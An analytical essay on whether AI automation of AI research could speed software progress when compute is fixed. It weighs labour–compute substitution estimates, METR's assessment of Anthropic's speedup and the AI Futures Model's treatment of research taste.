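However, a lab with unlimited labour could think about each experiment for as long as it liked. If we assume it would then choose perfectly, the ceiling of 32 already includes everything that selection can save, so multiplying it by ten would count the same gain twice.

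The skill of choosing experiments should probably be counted partly as labour and partly as compute. A thousand copies of a researcher can compare more options and check each other's reasoning, which is extra labour. But they all have the same knowledge, and the no-free-lunch theorem suggests that searching for new ideas with fewer experiments requires knowledge about the problem. A researcher who knows more about how training recipes behave can get more out of each run than any number of less knowledgeable copies, so this part of the skill should be counted with compute.

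The multiplier is itself limited. In the earlier example, where 2% of ideas worked and confirming one took ten times as much compute as screening it, perfect picking cut compute use by a factor of about 5.5. A multiplier of that size would raise the two ceilings to about 175 and 31 at most. The multiplier also has to keep growing as ideas get harder to find, or the ceilings will fall again.

### Estimates from AI companies' own spending

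Researchers have tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly, from what AI companies buy. As compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per employee. How much more depends on how well compute can replace people:

K/L is proportional to (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. The researchers used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got two opposite answers.

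Measuring compute in arithmetic operations gave a σ of about 2.6, or a ρ of about 0.6, which would mean that labour and compute replace each other easily and there is no ceiling. Measuring it as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest model gave a σ of about −0.1. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the margin of error includes zero, at which extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. Even the top of the 95% range, about 0.5, gives a ceiling of only about twice today's pace.

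The two measures disagree because prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Operations became much cheaper, and the companies bought far more of them per employee, as they would if chips could substitute for people. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly, but the companies hardly reduced the number of these experiments per employee, as if the experiments were essential.

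The researchers lean towards the second measure. Adding the size of the largest training runs to the analysis completely changed the result, which should not have happened if operations were the right measure. Their data are weak, though. They had the ratio of research compute to training compute for only one company in one year, and assumed it was the same for every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second result could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

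The analysis doesn't show where experiment selection belongs either, because it treats all employees as equally skilled. A company that learned to choose experiments better might get twice as much from the same staff and chips, but its ratio of chips to staff would not change.

### No ceiling does not guarantee acceleration

Progress could slow down even at ρ = 0. For software progress to feed on itself, each doubling of research input has to more than double software efficiency. One rough calculation uses figures from late 2022 onwards, when OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training language models about threefold. If compute has two thirds of the weight, research input grew by about 3.2-fold a year:

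ln 3 ÷ (⅔ ln 3.7 + ⅓ ln 2.3) ≈ 0.96

Each doubling of input therefore multiplied efficiency by 2^0.96, or slightly less than two. If the chips are fixed, only labour, a third of the input, can grow, and the exponent drops to about 0.32. Software would keep improving, but at a slowing rate. With Epoch AI's more recent guess of a tenfold gain each year, the exponent would be about 2.0 if both inputs grew and about 0.67, still below 1, if the chips were fixed.

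Davidson, by contrast, thinks the returns at ρ = 0 are comfortably high enough for an explosion. Much of the disagreement is again about whether better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they do, the compute term grows along with the labour term even though the stock of chips is fixed, and the exponent goes back to 0.96 or 2.0. Skill at choosing experiments would have the same effect if it improved in step with the algorithms.

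Experiments could settle some of this. Researchers have proposed randomly assigning teams different compute budgets and comparing how many useful innovations each team finds. Other experiments would test how well gains in small training runs carry over to large ones, or separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Running these experiments at frontier scale would be hard because only a few companies have enough compute.

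Such a trial could also show how selection enters the formula. The organisers would give good and bad choosers the same compute and as many AI assistants as they could use. The good choosers' advantage should shrink as the number of assistants grows if selection is a kind of labour, but remain if selection multiplies the value of each run.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much a leading lab has sped up comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They estimated that the pace had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

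The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

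METR tentatively credited about 80% of the current speedup to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

That last finding is the most relevant to the ceiling, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR's staff saw much of what they could not publish, so their conclusions may well be right.

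A doubled pace of capabilities progress implies a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and ρ is 0, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

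Other evidence on labour varies widely. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold boost from internal models. The company's contributors were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good as before. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an earlier post from Redwood Research, describes even a fourfold boost as very unlikely at the time. It defines the boost strictly, as equivalent to employees doing everything four times as fast without any AI.

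None of this narrows down ρ much. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast with fixed compute, labour would have to grow 4 to 9 times at ρ = 0, about 4.5 to 12 times at ρ = −0.2, and about 5 to 22 times at ρ = −0.4. Cotra's estimate and the staff's figure are compatible with all three values, because the pace is still too far below the ceilings at −0.2 and −0.4 for the three to give clearly different results.

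### How much of the speedup came from compute

Anthropic also had far more chips each year. Josh You shows in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold annually. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would therefore have sped up less than the one the assessment describes.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate the two. He uses a version of the formula with ρ = 0 and slightly unequal weights:

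software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, the lab has more good uses for each chip, and its best response is to double its research compute too. Progress then doubles, with labour contributing a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and compute a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, with the other 20% unexplained.

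The result assumes that each additional chip costs the same. If chips become more expensive as the lab takes more, the lab adds fewer and AI's part of the split grows. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that rising chip costs bring AI's part to 80% only if each doubling of compute makes the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive. AI's part would also reach 80% if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli finds such a small adjustment hard to believe a year into the speedup, because leading labs constantly think about how to allocate compute.

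The calculation is weaker on research compute, because the increase is inferred from Anthropic's incentives and not measured. Steady fourfold growth in total compute helps explain the old pace as much as the new one, so compute can explain part of the acceleration only if research compute grew faster than it used to. That is possible, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Anthropic could help settle the question, because compute allocation is one of the three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

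Tadepalli and METR may also mean different things by AI's share. If Anthropic added chips to research because AI had made its researchers more productive, then in one sense AI caused the whole speedup, including the part that came from the chips. But for a lab that can't get more chips, Tadepalli's split is the relevant one. If software progress doubled and AI's direct share was 44% on a logarithmic scale, the same AI systems with no extra research compute would have raised the pace by a factor of 2^0.44, or about 1.4. If the share was 80%, the factor would be about 1.7.

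METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% both combine the effects of faster coding, quicker debugging, more experiments and better choices of experiment, so neither isolates the effect of better choices. The interviews suggest that the number of experiments mattered a lot. One researcher whom Barlark quotes said they could "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and another said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks. A lab that tries ten ideas because trying them has become easy may even choose less carefully than before.

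To measure the gain from choosing experiments better, Anthropic would have to compare the compute it used for experiments with the number of improvements it confirmed, before and after the speedup. If research compute had doubled while confirmed improvements of similar size and difficulty had tripled, each unit of compute would have produced 1.5 times as many improvements. But some of that gain could have come from fewer bugs or from runs that needed less compute, so it would also need to count how many ideas it tested for each one that worked.

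## Whether skill at choosing experiments can feed its own growth

METR's assessment can't show whether better choices of experiments lead to still better ones, so forecasters have to model this. The most detailed attempt is the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to far surpassing people in about a year. The group expects that if software progress explodes without more chips, the main cause will be research taste, or skill at choosing experiments.

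### How the model works

Three equations carry the argument:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

effective compute = training compute × S

S is software efficiency, dS/dt is how fast it grows, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Throughput is how fast the lab can run experiments. The model calculates it from coding labour and experiment compute, using a production function with a ceiling like the one in the previous section. Taste is how much the lab gets out of each experiment, and the median human researcher has a taste of 1.

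Because taste multiplies throughput, it also multiplies the maximum speedup from coding labour. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, recalls in *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that unlimited coding labour would speed research up about 15-fold in the model. Doubling taste would make that 30-fold. The model also assumes that extra chips have diminishing returns, so doubling taste when coding is unlimited is worth as much as having 2.9 times the chips. These results depend on assumptions about how taste works, and the model would give much slower progress if taste were just another kind of labour.

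The lab's taste is the average taste of its researchers, with AI systems replacing everyone they surpass. At first they replace only the weakest researchers, so the average hardly changes. Once they are better than every researcher, the lab's taste is the same as theirs.

### When taste speeds up its own growth

Suppose AI systems now choose all the experiments, while the number of chips and the amount of coding stay fixed. Dividing the second equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

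growth rate = taste × throughput ÷ S^β

If taste didn't improve, each doubling of S would slow growth by a factor of 2^β. But the model assumes that each doubling of effective compute also brings m doublings of taste. With a fixed stock of chips, effective compute doubles whenever S does, so taste is proportional to S^m, and

growth rate is proportional to S^(m−β)

Progress from taste alone therefore speeds up only if m is greater than β. Taste doubles each time S grows by a factor of 2^(1/m). By then the growth rate has changed by a factor of 2^(1−β/m), so the next doubling of taste takes

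2^(β/m−1)

times as long as the last one.

Lifland's median estimates in December 2025 were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. With these numbers, software has to become about 16 times as efficient for taste to double. Further progress is then 2.4 times as hard but taste is twice as good, so the next doubling of taste takes about 20% longer. Better taste still speeds up its own improvement, but not enough to offset the rising difficulty.

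Lifland is very unsure of these parameters, so the group also ran many simulations with values drawn from the range Lifland considered plausible. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

In the median case of the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Only 17% of the newer simulations were at least that fast. The group attributes most of the change between the two models to a lower estimate of how quickly AI systems improve at research taste.

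The table shows how long several doublings of taste take in total, if the first takes one unit of time.

| Doublings of taste | Each takes 20% longer | Each takes as long as the last | Each takes 30% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 26 | 10 | 3.2 |

In the last column, the total never passes 3.3, however many doublings there are. Taste would become infinite in a finite time, which is impossible, so the equations must break down before then. The totals in the other columns have no such limit. But over the first three doublings, the columns differ by less than a factor of two, and the length of the first doubling matters just as much. A lab could therefore improve very quickly for a while without ever meeting the condition for acceleration.

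The full simulations also include growing compute and better coding, so progress in them can be fast even when taste alone would not be enough. With Lifland's December parameters, the model gave a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three. Both figures would be lower for a lab that couldn't get more chips.

### Where the numbers come from

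The group estimates β by starting the simulation in the 2010s and choosing the value that makes simulated progress match real progress since then. This is reasonable, but the estimate is uncertain because there is wide uncertainty about how fast software has improved.

The value of m is more of a guess. It combines two estimates:

- how much better the best human researcher's taste is than the median researcher's, which comes mostly from surveys and was 3.7-fold in December
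- how quickly AI systems move through the human range as effective compute grows, which the group takes from their past progress on other skills

The second estimate assumes that taste will improve about as fast as those other skills did. Lifland told AXRP that almost nobody had publicly studied how fast taste improves, although that rate is the most important number for predicting a very fast acceleration.

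In 2026 the group revised its forecasts twice. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the expected date of automated coding forward by more than a year, for reasons that all concerned coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, Lifland revised the estimates for taste, raising the ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4 and the speed at which AI systems gain taste from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Lifland made these changes because unpublished work by P-Zero Research, a new organisation, suggested that the AI model Opus 5 was already about as good as expert humans on tasks with checkable answers.

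The same update made very fast acceleration less likely in another way. In the earlier version, every software improvement took effect at once, but in the new one the lab must first train a new model. If an AI system discovers a better training method, the method doesn't improve its taste until a training run using it is finished. If a run takes three months, taste can't double every month, whatever m and β are.

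We can estimate m from the August numbers because it is proportional to the speed of improvement and to the logarithm of the top-to-median ratio. The table keeps β and everything else at Lifland's December values and ignores retraining.

| Estimates of taste | m | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
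| A third member of the group, August 2026 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

The three forecasters work together and have seen the same evidence, but their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. None is far from it, so a fairly small change in the evidence could move any of them across.

TasteVal, the test in which models and experts design experiments for the same coding agent, allows a rough check. The compute advantage of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which is four doublings a year. Suppose effective compute grew 40-fold a year, with tenfold from software and fourfold from more training compute. That is 5.3 doublings a year, so m would be about 4/5.3, or 0.75. Over the longer period from o1 to Opus 5.5, the advantage grew about 32-fold in roughly two years, so m would be about 0.47 if effective compute grew at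 the same rate. Both estimates are well above β.

This is the best evidence so far that taste could speed up its own growth, but it probably overstates m. The tasks suited the models, and nobody knows whether the compute savings would be as large in a lab's real research. Developers may also have trained the newer models specifically on research tasks, which could raise taste quickly for a year or two and then help less.

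Evidence from single projects suggests otherwise. Fable 5 found improvements to the speedrun more slowly as it went on, and AlphaZero needed more and more compute for each equal gain in strength. Both systems learned from their own results but didn't speed up. The fast growth in taste has come from replacing one model with the next, which took new training runs, more chips and a lot of human work.

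### Extrapolating beyond the best human

The model assumes that taste keeps growing by the same factor per standard deviation beyond the top human researcher. That researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median and has a taste of 3.7. An AI system three times as far above the median, at about nine standard deviations, would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 50. In the model, such a system is classed as a superintelligent AI researcher.

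Getting there from the top human's level takes 3.8 doublings of taste. At an m of 0.248, software would have to become about 38,000 times as efficient. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, all 3.8 doublings take about five times as long as the first. If each takes 30% less time than the last, they take about 2.5 times as long as the first.

We can't check this against real people, because none are at nine standard deviations. If everyone on Earth were an AI researcher, we would expect the best of them to be at about 6.4 standard deviations, with a taste of about 15. We can't tell from the survey answers whether the constant factor still holds at nine.

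*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that research taste has plenty of room to improve beyond the human level. The best researchers may have taste about ten times as good as those at the 90th percentile, despite having almost the same brains, genes and experience, and nothing suggests that they are near a limit. A population trillions of times larger would probably include people with similar brains whose taste was at least ten times better than anyone's today. AI systems could differ from us far more than those people would, so their taste could be better still.

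I find this persuasive as an argument that human taste isn't the maximum, but less so as an estimate of how much better taste could get, because the estimate depends heavily on the tenfold gap. In the AI Futures Model, the best researcher has only about twice the taste of one at the 90th percentile. With that smaller spread, the best person in a population a trillion times larger would be about four times as good as the best person on Earth, instead of about 70 times. Some of the apparent gap between researchers is also luck, since a person who happened to back the right idea will appear to have excellent taste.

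Taste must have some limit. The AI Futures Model includes one, so taste grows more slowly than the constant factor implies as it nears the limit. The 20% and 38% figures don't account for this slowdown, because the group found that the limit usually makes little difference before superintelligence. But the limit's value is a guess, and if the true limit is much lower, the compute saving would stop compounding and level off early.

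The ceiling from earlier sections suggests what a taste of 50 would require. Suppose that 2% of ideas work, screening an idea takes one unit of compute, and confirming one takes ten. A researcher who can rule out half of the duds uses about 35 units per success, and a perfect judge uses 11. If the first researcher is the median, perfect picking gives a taste of only about 3.2. If only one idea in 5,000 works, it gives a taste of about 230, so a taste of 50 is possible when good ideas are rare enough. When they are more common, the AI system would have to find more valuable ideas, learn more from each run, or confirm ideas with less compute. The model's definition of taste includes setting research directions and interpreting results, so these gains count.

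The Tastularity argument goes further and suggests that a researcher with enough taste could work out the next design from existing experiments. That may be true of some designs, but researchers would still have to measure noisy effects and surprises at larger scale. A lab that skipped every confirming run would soon be building on ideas that didn't work.

### Taste has to be learned

In the AI Futures Model, an AI system's taste depends only on its effective compute. Critics object that taste is knowledge about which experiments are worth running, and that a researcher can get it only from experiments. *You can't skip exploration* makes the same argument about learning in general, from running a business to juggling. If the argument is right, a lab with a fixed stock of chips may run short of both the experiments it needs for insights and the experience it needs to improve its taste.

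Taste also goes out of date, because old results become less relevant as the recipe changes. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 experiments a year and their relevance halves every year. In the long run, it has the equivalent of about 14,400 fresh experiments to learn from. If progress became ten times as fast, relevance would halve every five weeks, and the same 10,000 experiments a year would give it the equivalent of about 1,440. To avoid this, the lab would have to run ten times as many experiments or learn ten times as much from each.

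So fast progress makes some of the taste that produced it obsolete, and the model's equations leave this out. How serious this is depends on how general taste is. Knowing how to measure noise or tune a baseline should stay useful for years, while a feel for which learning rates suit a particular optimiser may be useless after the next change. The AI models tested on ArchitectureIQ were good at judging optimisers but poor at judging network designs, which suggests that much of their taste is specific.

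A lab could measure how quickly skill at choosing experiments becomes outdated by training a model on its logs up to a certain month to predict experimental results, then testing the model on experiments from each later month. If accuracy fell slowly, one set of experiments would support a lot of further progress.

Thinking for longer can partly replace experience, but each extra bit of thinking seems to help much less until new results come in. Extra thinking may have helped on TasteVal but made almost no difference on ArchitectureIQ. An AI system that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person might therefore choose experiments only slightly better, unless it can also learn something new between experiments.

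AI systems do have large advantages in gaining experience. A human researcher closely examines the results of perhaps a few hundred experiments in a career, while every copy of an AI system can learn from every run in the lab. Better software also reduces the compute that small experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips may run more of them each year. And coding agents already let human researchers run more experiments, which should make them better at choosing experiments too. The model also leaves that out, so its forecast may be too pessimistic in this respect.

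However, sharing experience is mostly a one-off gain. Once all the copies have learned what they can from the logs, their taste improves only as fast as new results arrive or as they get better at learning from old ones. For the saving to compound, the lab has to keep increasing how much its AI systems learn per experiment. Nobody has shown whether this gets easier or harder as the systems improve.

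A reply to the Tastularity argument describes how a lab could start by training AI systems to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, large and small. The systems would then skip any experiment whose result they could predict confidently and run the ones likely to teach them the most. People could never practise on that scale, but an AI system could, and each result would give it a clear training signal. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues have already trained a model in a similar way on published ideas, though it did worse on unpublished ones. A lab's own logs would also include methods that seemed better only because they were tuned more than the alternatives, and the systems would learn to predict these false wins along with the real ones.

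Taste also doesn't have to meet the condition for acceleration by itself. Better software lets a lab run more copies of its AI systems, run them faster and coordinate them better, and these gains multiply with those from better taste. The same reply includes a guess that counting taste would raise the exponent relating algorithmic improvement to AI research labour from 1.0 to 1.3, so a tenfold improvement would be worth about 20 times the labour instead of ten. But the writer had no strong view on how much taste adds, and the compute bottleneck still limits what the extra labour can achieve.

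### Criticism of AI 2027 that still applies

The *AI 2027* forecast handled the same question much more crudely and did not treat better taste as a separate quantity that fed back into itself. For each milestone, the forecasters guessed how long people alone would take to reach the next one and divided by how much AI would speed them up. In Lifland's rough example, a step that would take people three years would take three fifths of a year if AI made them five times as fast.

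Critics found errors in that forecast, and the newer model fixes several of them. The part of the older version that predicted when AI would automate coding assumed that doubling research speed would double progress forever, which ignored ideas getting harder to find. It also left out experiment compute, and a programming error overstated how much AI would help early on. Correcting how it modelled AI's help with research delayed the predicted date by about two years.

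The blogger titotal complained more broadly that hardly any data supported the model, and this complaint still applies to taste. The group replied that it would like more validation, but couldn't get it without leaving out factors that matter. That is fair, and a model with a guessed value for taste may be better than one that ignores it. But simulations can only carry the group's uncertainty about m through to the result, so the 38% mostly reflects how likely Lifland thought it was that taste would improve quickly.

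A simpler model can avoid the problem only by predicting less. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't distinguish taste from software engineering, so METR limits its model to the period before AI surpasses human researchers. METR notes that later progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient.

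The AI Futures Model may also separate coding from taste too sharply. Deciding which bug to look for is a small version of deciding which experiment to run, so an AI system that can manage long coding projects may already have a lot of taste. If so, coding skill and taste would improve together, and the model would be wrong to treat full automation of coding as a separate stage that comes first.

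Averaging everyone's taste is another weak point, because the best few researchers at a lab often set directions for everyone else. Their taste therefore probably deserves more weight than their share of the staff. An AI system with better taste than those few could change the whole lab's direction long before it replaced most of the researchers.

### Tracking efficiency instead of taste

Tom Davidson and his colleague Houlden address the same question in Forethought's models without estimating taste. They look at how much less compute AI systems need each year for the same performance, and treat that gain as an increase in the number of AI researchers working in parallel. They then adjust this increase upwards because software progress also makes the researchers more capable. If each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the effective number of researchers, progress speeds up.

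The two conditions have the same form. In Forethought's version, each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the last, where r is the number of doublings that each doubling of research brings. The AI Futures Model replaces r with m/β, which is about 0.79 with Lifland's December medians. The *AI 2027* forecast used r values of about 1.6 to 2.8.

Researchers have measured efficiency for much longer than taste, so Forethought's approach currently has better data. Its weakness is that it converts efficiency into a number of researchers. Doubling a lab's taste doubles what it gets from its chips, by definition, but doubling its AI researchers without adding chips less than doubles its research output. Under the AI Futures Model's assumptions, even twice as much coding labour counts for only about 1.4 times as much. Taste is therefore the more useful quantity for a lab that can't get more chips.
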